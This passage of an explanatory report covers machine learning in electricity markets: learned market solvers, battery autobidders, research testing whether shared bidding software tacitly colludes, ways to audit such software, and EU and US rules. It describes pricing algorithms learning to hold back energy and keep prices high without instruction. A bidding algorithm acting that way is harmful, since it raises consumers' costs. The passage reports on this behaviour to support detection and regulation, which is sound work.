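|---|---|
| 0.5% | 64 times as fast |
| 1% | 925 times as fast |
| 2% | 1,113 times as fast |

This speed is useful for studying thousands of possible days, but it matters little for a single market run. The conventional solver took 711 seconds for all the scenarios, assuming 24 processors shared the work perfectly. That is about 0.07 seconds of one processor's time per scenario. US system operators solve this kind of problem every five minutes, according to *Optimization Learning* (2025), although their versions are more detailed.

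Europe's auction takes much longer to clear, so speeding it up would help more. But when bids are indivisible, even the best schedule can cost more than the bound, so the test could reject a correct answer.

The guarantee also applies only to the cost of the schedule, not to the prices. Suppose demand at B is 101 MW instead of 150. A produces 100 MW and B produces 1 MW, for €2,050. If the second network predicts a price of €20 everywhere, the bound is €2,020 and the gap is only 1.5 per cent, so the program accepts the prediction. The correct price at B is still €50. Customers would pay €3,030 too little, most of which would be lost by whoever receives the congestion income, and plant B would be told to run at a loss.

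Klamkin and colleagues report gaps in cost but not price errors. *PGLearn* (2025), a public collection of solved grid problems, includes the dual values, which would let researchers measure price errors directly. *Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting Using Merit-Order Curves Time Series* (2025) reports a similar problem in forecasting, where models that predicted supply and demand curves well did not necessarily predict the price well. A small error where the curves cross can greatly affect the predicted price.

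A safer way to use machine learning is to speed up the solver but still have it compute the final answer. *Learning to Clear Peer-to-Peer Energy Markets* (2026) does this for markets in which households and small producers trade with one another. These markets compute prices through repeated rounds of calculation, and a neural network adjusts each round to reach the answer sooner. The researchers prove that the process reaches a valid market result whatever the network's weights are, so poor training slows the calculation but does not corrupt the prices. In simulations, the method needed far fewer rounds, but it worked less well when the structure of the market changed. The researchers have not yet tested it on real market data.

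If a neural network set the prices by itself, an auditor could replay it and confirm that the approved version had produced €50, but not that €50 was the cost of the next megawatt-hour or that the line had been full. A plant owner who believed the price should have been €60 would have no calculation to dispute. Traders might also learn which bids make the network produce wrong prices, and profit from them without breaking any written market rule. An operator could avoid these problems by solving the optimisation afterwards and settling payments at the solver's prices, but plants and batteries would already have acted on the network's prices.

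## Auditing bidding algorithms

Anyone who can recompute a market can also study its bids by changing one and seeing how prices and profits change. A 2026 study used this method to examine autobidders, the programs that bid on behalf of many large batteries. These programs might keep prices above the competitive level even if nobody has instructed them to.

### From a battery's charge to a bid stack

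A gas plant's bid starts from the cost of its fuel, but a battery's operator has already paid for the stored energy, so the main cost of selling it now is the money the operator could have earned by selling it later.

Suppose it is 17:00 and a 100 MW battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, enough for one hour at full power. The forecast price is $120 per megawatt-hour for the coming hour, $300 for the hour after that and $180 for the third. Each megawatt-hour sold now gives up $300. If the battery held 250 megawatt-hours, it could sell at full power in the two expensive hours and still have 50 left, so the last megawatt-hour would be worth only $120. (The example ignores energy losses and wear.)

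The owner's risk setting matters because forecasts are uncertain. The $300 might be the average of an 80 per cent chance of $200 and a 20 per cent chance of $700. An owner who can tolerate risk would hold out for $300, while a cautious one might want to sell part of the energy for $200 if possible. With 100 megawatt-hours stored, the cautious owner's bid stack at 17:00 might be:

| Quantity | Lowest price accepted | Reason |
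|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | $200 | Secures some income |
| 50 MW | $300 | Average value of selling later |
| 20 MW | $1,000 | Kept for a sudden shortage |

If the market clears at $250, the battery discharges 30 MW and keeps the rest.

Australia's National Electricity Market sets a price for each region every five minutes. A battery bids in ten price bands for discharging and ten for charging. The band prices are fixed from 12:30 the day before, but bidding software can move quantities between bands until shortly before each interval. Each of these changes, called a rebid, must include a brief, verifiable reason. The software also works out how much capacity to reserve for frequency services, for which a battery is paid to stand ready to correct the grid's frequency.

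*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) infers that owners rarely override the software's bids, because recalculating and submitting a whole day's stacks is too difficult. Fluence (2026), which supplies the bidding software Mosaic, told the Australian government that traders "can and do often" add limits or replace bids by hand. Neither source counts the overrides. Fluence's examples are days of extreme prices in June 2025, and Eschenbaum's study excludes six such days, four of them in that month. They could both be right if traders intervene when prices are extreme and leave ordinary evenings to the software.

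### High prices that nobody arranged

Tacit collusion means that competitors keep prices high without any agreement, because each expects to lose from starting a price war. Suppose two battery owners each earn $10,000 an evening by holding back some energy. If one of them sells more, it earns $15,000 that evening, but both then compete and earn $6,000 every evening afterwards. If γ is the weight on the next evening's profit relative to this one's, holding back pays when

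10,000 / (1 − γ) ≥ 15,000 + 6,000 γ / (1 − γ)

which is true when γ is at least 5/9, or about 0.56. An algorithm that learns by trial and error could discover this without any instruction to collude.

*Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion*, a staff paper from the AEMC, which makes the Australian market's rules, collects evidence from elsewhere. In a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, learning algorithms consistently came to charge prices above the competitive level without communicating. A study of German petrol stations found that margins rose by 9 per cent on average after stations adopted pricing algorithms, and by 29 per cent where only two stations shared a postcode.

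The staff paper describes electricity as especially exposed because every megawatt-hour is the same, customers hardly respond to wholesale prices, and the same companies bid against each other every five minutes. These companies can also see a lot about one another, which makes it easier to notice and respond to a competitor's moves. The paper therefore recommends publishing only what bidders need to bid efficiently, and warns against revealing how much a competitor can store or generate.

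### Shared software and the reform of July 2025

A program that bids for several competing owners is a further concern, because it could take all their profits into account without any threat of a price war.

Eschenbaum studied 52 large Australian batteries from April 2025 to February 2026 and identified the software used by 42 of them from public sources. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran about two-thirds of this capacity. Tesla's share was 59 per cent in Queensland and 57 per cent in Victoria, and Fluence's was 63 per cent in New South Wales.

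Both suppliers point out that many new companies are entering the market. Fluence estimates that newcomers will control around 40 per cent of the battery capacity expected by the end of 2027. But if the newcomers choose the same two products, there will be fewer independent bidders than owners.

On 1 July 2025 the market operator began to publish the combined charge of each region's batteries and each battery's charge level on the previous trading day. A paper by the commission's staff, dated July 2024, had warned against revealing this kind of information, but WattClarity's *AEMC releases July 2024 working paper ‘Addressing the risk of algorithmic collusion’* (2025) shows that the commission did not release the paper until September 2025, two months after the reform.

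Eschenbaum measured the correlation in rebid timing between pairs of batteries. A correlation of 1 would mean that both batteries in a pair always rebid together.

| Pair of batteries | Before the reform | After |
|---|---|---|
| Same software, same region | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same software, different regions | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different software, same region | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different software, different regions | 0.050 | 0.035 |

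The evidence on the bids themselves is weaker. The correlation between discharge bids hardly changed for batteries with the same software in the same region (0.369 before and 0.371 after). The stronger co-movement that Eschenbaum reports comes from a fall of about 0.04 in the correlations for other pairs.

The reform also seems to have helped batteries bid better. A different energy bid would have earned the owner at least $1 more in 21.7 per cent of sampled cases before the reform and 8.8 per cent after it. The pre-reform period covers only April to June, so the season may explain part of both changes.

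Batteries can behave alike without colluding. If two batteries receive the same forecast of a shortage at 19:00, both will save energy for it, even if the software serves each owner separately. To detect collusion, Eschenbaum needed cases in which a battery's bid hurt its own owner and helped the software's other customers.

### Recomputing the market with one bid changed

Fluence argues that owners have a strong incentive not to hold back, because a battery that isn't dispatched isn't paid. Eschenbaum looked for evenings on which batteries gave up this money anyway, in four steps:

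1. Estimate what each battery's stored energy is worth.
2. Take one battery's bid and move 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the capacity offered just above the market price down to that price, so that the battery sells more.
3. Recompute the market with every other bid unchanged.
4. Compare the owner's extra profit with the losses of batteries that use the same software but belong to other companies.

For the first step, Eschenbaum worked backwards from 22:00 with the formula

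V_t(S) = max over S′ of [ π(S, S′) + δ E V_(t+1)(S′) ]

V_t(S) is the value of holding charge S at time t, S′ is the charge left for the next interval, π is the profit from going from S to S′, and δ is the weight on future profit. E is an average over what the market might do next. The slope of V is the value of one more stored megawatt-hour, which in the earlier example was $300 with little energy stored and $120 with a lot.

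The third step used an open-source copy of the operator's clearing program. The median difference between its prices and the official ones was $0.05 per megawatt-hour, and more than 97 per cent of its prices were within $20 of the official ones.

Suppose the price is $200 per megawatt-hour and a battery's stored energy is worth $110 per megawatt-hour. Over five minutes, the battery is selling 3 megawatt-hours (36 MW) and holding back another 2 (24 MW). Selling those 2 as well would lower the price to $194. The owner would gain 2 × $84 = $168 on the extra energy and lose 3 × $6 = $18 on the energy it was already selling, a net gain of $150. Other companies' batteries with the same software are selling 30 megawatt-hours (360 MW), so they would lose 30 × $6 = $180.

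An owner who cared only about its own profit would have sold. Holding back makes sense if the software also counts the other owners' losses. The conduct parameter λ measures how heavily it counts them. With a gain of G for the owner and an effect of H on the others, holding back is consistent with λ if

G + λH ≤ 0

In the example, this requires λ to be at least 150/180, or about 0.83. When λ is 0, each battery serves only its owner, and when λ is 1, the software gives the other owners' profits the same weight as the owner's.

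Real bids never fit any λ perfectly. Eschenbaum therefore chose the λ that minimises

Q(λ) = average of w × max(G + λH, 0)²

where the weights w balance the sample. The example adds 22,500 to the sum if λ is 0, 3,600 if λ is 0.5, and nothing if λ is 1 (taking w as 1).

The test used 49,481 changed bids between 16:00 and 22:00, from 12 batteries run by Tesla's software and 7 run by Fluence's. The estimated λ was at least 0.75, and mostly 1, when a supplier's software ran roughly 30 to 70 per cent of the battery capacity offered within one price band of the market price. Below about 30 per cent, the test showed no sign that the software accounted for other owners. Above 70 per cent, too few cases involved more than one owner to draw a conclusion.

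Eschenbaum treats 30 per cent as a real threshold because the sample below it was large enough to detect an effect of the size found above it. But the effect might be smaller below 30 per cent. If the other batteries in the example were selling only 120 MW, they would lose $60, and even software that maximised everyone's combined profit would sell. The threshold may therefore be the point where holding back becomes profitable.

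### Could something else explain the forgone profit?

An estimate of λ near 1 is weak evidence by itself. A lower price hurts nearly every battery that is selling, so H is usually negative, and a higher λ then makes more of the forgone profits look reasonable for almost any group of batteries. The evidence has to come from how much better the fit is with the right group than with others.

Eschenbaum therefore built 500 placebo groups from batteries with different software and different owners, each matching the real group in number of batteries and capacity. None improved the fit as much as the real group. If the software made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 500. The result also counts against the idea that owners held back because their contracts paid more when prices were high, since the placebo groups would have reflected that motive equally well.

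A bid can look foolish once the price is known, so another check tested whether hindsight explained the effect. The effect was strongest in rebids made within 15 minutes of the interval, when forecasts are good, and it disappeared in bids made more than an hour ahead.

Hidden costs are harder to rule out, at least for Fluence. If discharging wears a battery out more than Eschenbaum assumed, holding energy back may be sensible. For Tesla's software, the hidden cost would have to be $16 or $59 per megawatt-hour in two of the four ranges of market share, and no cost could explain the results in the other two. For Fluence's, it would have to be $8, $11, $15 or $28, depending on the range. The largest error that Eschenbaum found in the estimated value of stored energy was about $11, so an ordinary error could explain the $8 result. Eschenbaum nevertheless writes in the paper's conclusion that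 the required cost is above this largest error in every range.

The fit also appears to improve by no more than about 30 per cent, even at λ = 1. Most of the unexplained forgone profit, measured by Q, has some other cause.

Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about 5.5 million Australian dollars a year, with $3.1 million from Tesla's software and $2.4 million from Fluence's. If a single battery had changed its bid in the most profitable way, the regional price would have fallen by a median of $1.28 per megawatt-hour. Eschenbaum thinks the true cost is probably higher, because several batteries may hold back together and the fleet is growing. But a battery that sells energy at 18:00 can't sell it again at 19:00, so the later price might rise, and the estimate doesn't seem to subtract that increase.

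The study is a single-author working paper that covers two suppliers and less than a year of trading. It holds all other bids fixed, so it can't show how competitors would respond to the change. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Wholesale electricity markets performance report* (2026) found no indication of sustained market power across the whole market, but says that automation and battery bidding make conduct harder to assess. An effect of a dollar or two on some evenings is compatible with that finding.

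The suppliers' statements date from January 2026, before this version of the paper. Tesla (2026) says its software follows limits set by people and cannot coordinate with others without explicit human input. The company also says independent verification of the bidding algorithm could increase confidence.

### Four learning generators

Eschenbaum's test doesn't show how software might learn to act this way. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) studies that learning, using separate algorithms on a simulated grid with seven buses and four competing generators.

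Each generator learns a single number, β, which sets how steeply its bid rises with its output:

bid = true cost + β × (output / capacity)

A plant with a true cost of €20 and a β of 100 bids €70 for power at half its capacity. After each round, each generator receives data on its own output, its profit and the price at every bus, but not on the other generators' bids. The algorithms trained for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings, which differed in demand, the spread of the generators' costs, and whether lines could become full.

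Prices rose much further above the competitive level when lines could become full. But a full line can give one plant market power without collusion. If customers behind the line can't do without the plant, it can bid high whatever the others do. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore picked three suspicious settings with limited line capacity and ran three tests on each.

The test for punishment forced one generator to pursue the highest immediate profit and tracked the others' bids. If the generators were tacitly colluding, the others should lower their bids for a while, making the deviation unprofitable, and then return to high prices.

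To test whether the algorithms' behavior depended on foresight and memory, the researchers retrained them with little weight on future profit and little record of past rounds. An algorithm that has no record of a deviation and gives no weight to future profit has no basis for punishing the deviation.

The last test checked for unused short-term gains. Starting from the learned bids, each generator in turn switched to its most profitable bid. Under tacit collusion, that generator's profits should rise at first and then fall below their original level as the others respond.

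| Setting | Punishment | Foresight and memory | Unused short-term gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost spread | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Low demand, medium cost spread | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Medium demand, large cost spread | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A pass means the behaviour is consistent with tacit collusion. In the setting that failed every test, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices to market power.

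Two of the passed tests need qualification. With a medium cost spread, one of the three remaining generators hardly reacted to the deviation. The researchers had also expected removing foresight and memory to lower the bids. It didn't do so consistently, but they counted the test as passed because the punishment disappeared. Much of the high price in these two settings therefore probably came from market power as well.

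The results also can't show how common collusion would be. The researchers chose settings that already looked suspicious and kept demand and costs the same in every round. During training, part of each algorithm also had access to information about the whole market, including what competitors did. Separate companies would not normally share this information, although a supplier training software for several customers might.

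### Collusion or poor exploration?

High prices can also result from bad learning. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated simple algorithms that bid on behalf of batteries. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, and the paper showed that the cause could be too little exploration: they stopped trying alternatives too early.

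The two battery owners above show how this could happen. Suppose each has an algorithm that tries both holding back and selling more. By chance, both hold back in the same early rounds and earn $10,000, and both sell more in the other early rounds and earn $6,000. Neither sells more while the other holds back, so neither algorithm records the $15,000 that this would earn. Both algorithms therefore estimate that holding back earns the most, and they stop experimenting. Prices stay high although neither algorithm would punish the other for selling more.

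*The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2024) found seemingly collusive behaviour even among algorithms that had no information about their competitors' actions and so couldn't learn to respond to them. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) reports that an earlier version of Abada and Lambin's study found less of this behaviour when more companies took part or the algorithms explored competitive bids more often.

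The remedy for high prices depends on their cause. Better algorithms may solve the problem if it comes from poor exploration, but may keep prices high more effectively if it comes from punishment. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov found in simulations that some more sophisticated algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones. Abada and Lambin also suggest that a regulator could intervene while the algorithms are learning.

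The tests by Seredyński and Tsaousoglou partly answer this objection. Unused short-term gains don't help answer it, because an algorithm that never tried the better bid would also leave them unused. Punishment is better evidence, because poor exploration alone would not explain why an algorithm lowers its bid after a deviation and raises it again later, or why it stops doing so once it has no memory. However, the forced deviation may have put the neural networks in a situation they had rarely encountered in training, so their response could be accidental. Repeating the training from different random starting points would show whether the pattern is reliable.

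Eschenbaum's test can't identify punishment, but the placebo groups help address the objection that the program had simply learned badly. A program that had learned badly should give up profit whether or not the beneficiaries used the same software. Fluence also says that Mosaic doesn't use reinforcement learning, but uses machine learning to forecast prices and a written optimisation to compute the bids. If so, poor exploration can't explain Mosaic's results, though a fault in the shared forecast might.

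### What an auditor could learn from the code

Eschenbaum used public data to test the software's conduct without seeing its code. This was possible because Australia publishes each battery's bids and outsiders can closely reproduce the market's results. One researcher was able to run this test, although the commission's staff had feared that detecting algorithmic collusion might be prohibitively expensive. In Europe, where exchanges usually publish only totals, a regulator would have to run the test.

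No public record lists which software each battery uses. Eschenbaum had to compile a list by hand, couldn't identify the software for ten batteries, and couldn't tell whether any owner had changed supplier. Tesla supports recording, when a battery is registered, who operates it or influences its bids.

An auditor with access to the software and its logs could replace Eschenbaum's estimate of the value of stored energy with the figure the program used. This would settle much of the doubt about hidden costs. In a program like the one Fluence describes, the auditor could also see what the optimisation maximises and whether that includes other customers' profits.

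Reading a bidding algorithm's objective might not be enough to audit it. Suppose one battery's sale lowers the price by $1, but six batteries with the same software usually sell at the same time and lower it by $6. A forecasting model trained on these records might attribute the full $6 drop to each battery's sale. The software would then limit each battery's sales to protect that battery's revenue, and the result would resemble collusion even though the code never refers to other owners. An auditor could find the error by recomputing the market price with and without one battery's sale and comparing the difference with the model's forecast.

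An auditor could replay the program's decisions even if nobody could read the program. The auditor could edit the input data for one evening, moving 100 megawatt-hours from the supplier's other customers to batteries with different software while keeping the region's total charge unchanged, and then rerun the program. If a bid serves only its owner, it should stay about the same. The auditor could also put copies of the software in a simulated market and force one to deviate, as Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did, without disturbing the real market.

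Examining one company's program by itself can miss how it interacts with another company's. The commission's staff describe two booksellers whose software repriced the same textbook on Amazon. One charged 1.27 times its competitors' average price, and the other charged 0.9983 times the lowest competing price. Each rule is easy to read, but together they raised the price by about 27% in every round, until it reached $23 million.

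Intent is harder to establish from bids. Public data may show that a battery gave up profit and that others benefited, but not whether anyone planned it. Even the code shows only what the program does. To learn whether its designers wanted this result, or knew about it and left it alone, an investigator would need design documents, test results and messages. The investigator would also need to know whether a person or the program made each bid because, according to Fluence, a trader's manual rebid can look identical to an automated one.

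The reason attached to each rebid gives auditors little help, since a reason such as "Forecast price for 18:30 rose by $40" may be true whether the software served one owner or all of them. Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER’s consultation paper* (2026) argues that there is no way to tell a legitimate reason from a wish to increase profit. AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services* (2026) suggests keeping records that would show the key factors behind an automated rebid. Keeping them is voluntary until AER amends its rebidding guideline, which it has postponed.

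## What laws and standards require

European and US rules require records, tests and human oversight for some of the software that runs grids or bids in markets. No binding rule described here requires a model that a person can read. The duties depend on what the software does and who uses it. For example, they differ between a transmission operator that lets a neural network switch lines without anyone approving each action and a company that uses an autobidder to trade the output of a 50 MW battery.

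### When the EU AI Act treats grid software as high-risk

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, so a relay threshold that an engineer wrote does not count. A decision tree distilled from a neural network is probably still an AI system under the Act, even if people can read it, because an algorithm derived the tree's tests from data.

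*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety purposes such as performance optimisation, automation or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

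That last exception matters because the supplier decides a product's intended purpose. The switching network's supplier could say it is meant to cut redispatch costs, but a wrong switch can overload a line or black out a city, and that danger still counts under the exception.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) interpret the category. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the guidelines include software only if it is a safety component, serves the operation of one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and is used by a company that the government has designated as a critical entity. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them in May, before the amendment became law.

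The European Commission's reasoning suggests that a program that switches power lines by itself would be high-risk, although none of its examples is such a program. The Commission excludes from the high-risk category a tool that warns the control room of possible outages, partly because the operator decides what to do and the tool does not act. It includes a system that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a trade report republished by Bayern Innovativ, also counts systems for switching operations as safety components.

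A grid operator with an independent safety filter could still argue that the filter is the safety component and the neural network behind it is not. The operator could point out that the Commission excludes software that forecasts demand when other systems handle the core safety functions. If regulators accepted this argument, operators would have a good reason to install filters, but the Act's logging duty would not apply to the network.

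The autobidder appears to fall outside the category, because its purpose is to earn money. The Commission's examples do not mention bidding software, but they exclude a program that forecasts grid imbalances. Errors in those forecasts could mislead traders and affect the grid's stability, but the Commission considers the link to any harm too indirect.

The exception for dangerous failures could matter if many batteries use the same autobidder. A fault that stopped one 50 MW battery would hardly endanger anyone, but one that stopped 60 at once would remove 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's fastest reserves are sized to cover. Even then, the owners might not be designated critical entities.

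### The duties in Articles 12 to 15

Articles 12 to 15 of the Act, which the amendment left unchanged, set requirements for the system itself. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, is mainly responsible for meeting them. A grid operator that builds its own switching network is both its provider and its user.

| Article | What a high-risk system must have |
|---|---|
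| 12, record-keeping | Automatic logs of relevant events throughout its life |
| 13, transparency | Output that its user can interpret, and instructions that state its accuracy and limits |
| 14, human oversight | Means for people to monitor it, override it and stop it |
| 15, robustness | Suitable accuracy, and protection against errors, faults and attacks |

Article 12 states what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. The operator of the switching network might therefore log every action but not the measurements behind it or the version of the model. Without these, an auditor could not replay the decision. Technical standards could require operators to log them.

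Providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The final report on the Iberian blackout appeared almost 11 months after the event, so investigators would need to secure these logs early.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability. It requires that users be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately, but the instructions have to cover ways of explaining the output only "where applicable". A supplier could probably comply by adding post-hoc explanations to a black box, although these can misrepresent what the model computed.

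Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware of automation bias, though awareness may not prevent it. A stop button alone isn't enough for the switching network, because pressing it leaves every line as the network last set it, and that arrangement may be wrong ten minutes later. Engineers therefore have to decide beforehand what the safe state is and who takes over.

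Article 15 covers many of the dangers described in the sections on false measurements and tampering. The system must handle errors in its inputs, with a backup if necessary, and its developers must guard against manipulated training data. The Act sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of switching errors.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of infrastructure software assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to approve the switching network before it goes into service. National authorities can later demand the network's documents and logs, and in some circumstances its source code. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act What Energy Executives Should Know Before August 2026*, a legal guide for the energy industry.

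These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for assessing systems.

A system already in service on that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, or by August 2030 if it is intended for public authorities. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. A company that puts a controller into service in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could avoid the duties indefinitely.

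### Algorithmic trading under REMIT

Europe's main rule for the autobidder is REMIT, which prohibits insider trading and market manipulation in wholesale energy markets. Article 5a, in force since May 2024, covers trading in which an algorithm sets any part of an order, such as its price, quantity or timing, with little or no human intervention. The article applies equally to a neural network and to a written optimisation.

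*Article 5a Algorithmic trading* (Better Regulation, 2024) requires a company that uses algorithmic trading to have effective controls that keep its systems within suitable limits and prevent erroneous orders. The company must also have a plan for failures, fully test and properly monitor its systems, and notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, that it uses algorithmic trading.

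The regulator may ask the company to describe its strategies, trading limits, controls and tests, and the company must keep records of these. The company might write, for example, that its battery charges when the forecast price is low and sells when it is high. The article does not require a reason for each bid.

ACER's *Open letter on the notifications of algorithmic trading and direct electronic access* (2024) gives examples of what companies must report. The duty covers programs that a company built itself, third-party trading programs of any complexity, and exchange functions that automatically split or redirect an order. An autobidder that submits its own bids is therefore covered, but a program that only suggests trades for a person to place is not. The duty also excludes standard order types with fixed parameters and software that only forwards orders.

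Willis and Parker, in *Are you ready for REMIT II?*, explain who is responsible when several companies run one battery. One company may operate the battery with an algorithm it developed while another places the orders. The company that places the orders has to comply with Article 5a, so the lawyers advise it to secure the necessary information by contract. The tracing condition addresses this problem, where one company understands the algorithm and another is responsible for the orders.

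Financial law sets detailed standards on this point that Article 5a lacks. *General organisational requirements*, the UK version of an EU rule for investment firms, requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's trading algorithms work. The power exchange Nord Pool recommends that everyone with more than a marginal role in an algorithm's life cycle have a general understanding of how it works, and that compliance staff know enough to challenge its developers. Nord Pool updated this voluntary advice for the revised law in its *REMIT Best Practice Report* (2026).

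A general understanding is a modest requirement, because someone could know that an autobidder forecasts prices and then maximises expected profit without being able to explain why it held back 20 MW at 18:05.

Competition law might also apply to shared bidding software. According to Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct*, the European Commission expects that it may find more cases of collective dominance because of algorithms. In such cases, companies hold a dominant position together without any agreement. But the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors. Battery operators that hold energy back to keep prices high leave room for competitors, so regulators would need a different legal theory.

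### Intent when software chose the bid

The lawyers Willis and Parker report that European energy regulators generally think a company can manipulate a market unintentionally. An order can break REMIT just by sending a false or misleading signal. The regulator then has to prove the bid's effect, but not why an autobidder made it. Willis and Parker therefore advise designers to prevent both unintentional and deliberate manipulation.

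Market manipulation is harder to prove in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates most wholesale electricity markets, and its anti-manipulation rule prohibits fraud and deceit. FERC has to show that a company acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly, and a high bid is not fraud by itself.

Investigators have often relied on messages between traders, which a neural network does not produce. In 2013, for example, FERC ordered Barclays and four of its traders to pay $453 million in penalties, citing messages about moving prices to benefit other positions. Barclays contested the case and settled in 2017 for $105 million.

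Suppose an autobidder learns to trade at a loss in one market because those trades move a price that determines what its owner earns on a larger contract. If the designer included that contract in the program's objective to encourage such trades, the design documents may prove intent. If a trader noticed the pattern and let it continue, FERC could argue that the company knew. If nobody looked, FERC would have to show that running the program without checking it was reckless.

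A loss-making trade that helps another position has traditionally been a sign of manipulation, but a badly trained program also makes losing trades. An auditor could replay the program without the other position. If the losing trades disappeared, that would show the program was responding to that position and make poor training a less likely explanation. FERC would still have to connect the trades to someone's knowledge or recklessness.

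A rule that depends on knowledge can also discourage companies from looking closely at their own software. Article 5a reduces this problem because failing to test or monitor a program is a breach in itself, whatever the company intended. Several US system operators partly avoid the need to prove intent by automatically replacing high bids with an estimate of cost when a supplier could otherwise control the price.

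A US legal overview on Mondaq (2026) warns that generators that use similar AI models could face allegations of collusion or manipulation even if they coordinated unintentionally. It recommends audit trails and human oversight as a defence. FERC requires sellers to keep for five years the data behind the prices they bill, but this requirement does not clearly cover the version of the model that chose a bid.

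### US rules on changing grid software

NERC's critical-infrastructure standards are the most relevant US rules for the switching network. They bind the owners and operators of important grid systems, and FERC can enforce them. CIP-010, the standard on configuration changes, requires companies to keep a baseline of the installed software and to authorise and document changes to it. Companies must also check control centres in the highest category for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

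This resembles the approved baseline in the section on tampering, but the standard was written for ordinary software. If engineers replace only the file containing the neural network's weights, it may be unclear whether they have changed the baseline. The required checks cover security controls, such as passwords and network access, so a company could fully document a new version of the switching network without testing whether it switches lines well.

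Mondaq notes that the change-control rules may be hard to meet when companies update their models often or run them with little human oversight. One remedy is to approve the training process and its tests, as described earlier, but the standards do not expressly provide for this. A single 50 MW battery would normally be too small for CIP-010 to apply.

Other reliability standards hold the transmission operator responsible for keeping the grid within its limits, and companies can face penalties even for unintentional violations. NERC also requires recorders that capture currents and voltages at selected substations during a disturbance. The recordings would show investigators what happened on the lines after the neural network acted, but not what the neural network received or computed.

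### State inquiries and voluntary guidance

US state regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. Arizona's commission has asked electric, gas and water utilities about their use of it in forecasting, procurement and planning. The commission was expected to hold a workshop in October 2026, according to Mondaq.

Besides the inventory described earlier, New York's order of 17 September requires utilities to disclose their policies and procedures for AI, which the commission will assess against accepted governance frameworks, according to Utility Dive. The commission's concerns include opaque systems, invented answers and software that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

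New York defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Read literally, this definition could include an ordinary dispatch optimisation as well as the switching network. That breadth does little harm in an inventory, but it would matter more if the commission later attached costly duties to every system in it. The order does not cover independent battery owners that only sell power wholesale.

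The most relevant security guidance is voluntary. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The document advises operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, establish governance and testing, and keep human oversight and fail-safe procedures. NERC's white papers, including one on machine learning in real-time operations, are also advisory, because only the standards that FERC approves are mandatory.

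SAFERai.power, an EPRI initiative launched in 2026, is developing tools for the same work. T&D World lists three: a framework of risks and degrees of autonomy, templates for suppliers and utilities to document their evidence, and open-source software for assessing a system. The framework will include ways AI can fail and guardrails against those failures. Explainability is one of the initiative's priorities. Its more than 25 founding members include NERC, PJM and Microsoft.

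Utilities could use these templates to demand the same evidence from every supplier, which would help small utilities in particular. A utility could ask, for instance, for the cases where a switching controller failed in testing. But nobody has to join or publish an assessment, and suppliers are helping to write the tests for their own products.

### The two programs under each set of rules

The table shows the main binding rules that apply if the switching network is high-risk and the transmission operator is a critical entity. It lists the AI Act's duties as they will apply from December 2027.

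| Program | Records | Who can inspect them | Must anyone explain a decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching network, EU | Event logs for at least six months, technical documents | National AI authority | Its user must be able to interpret the output |
| Switching network, US | Authorised software changes, grid disturbances | NERC, its regional bodies and FERC | No |
| Autobidder, EU | Strategy, limits, controls and tests | National energy regulator, and ACER in some cross-border cases | No, only the strategy on request |
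| Autobidder, US | Bids, and data behind billed prices | FERC and the market's monitor | No general duty, though FERC can ask questions in an investigation |

The people affected have even fewer rights than the table suggests. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it expressly excludes critical infrastructure. If the switching network disconnects a factory, the owner has no right under the Act to learn why. The owner might sue, but according to Mondaq, it may be hard under US negligence law to identify who is responsible for an opaque model's error.

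Tools that only advise can fall entirely outside the AI Act's high-risk duties. If the same network recommended each switching action and an operator carried it out, the Commission's reasoning suggests that it might no longer be high-risk, and the Act would then not require a log. But operators may accept nearly every recommendation, and the effect on the grid would then be almost the same as if the network acted directly. An investigator would need a log just as much in either case.

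Australia's rule on reasons for rebids comes closer to requiring an explanation for a market decision, though it has the limits described in the section on bidding.

### Cost, vagueness and slower adoption

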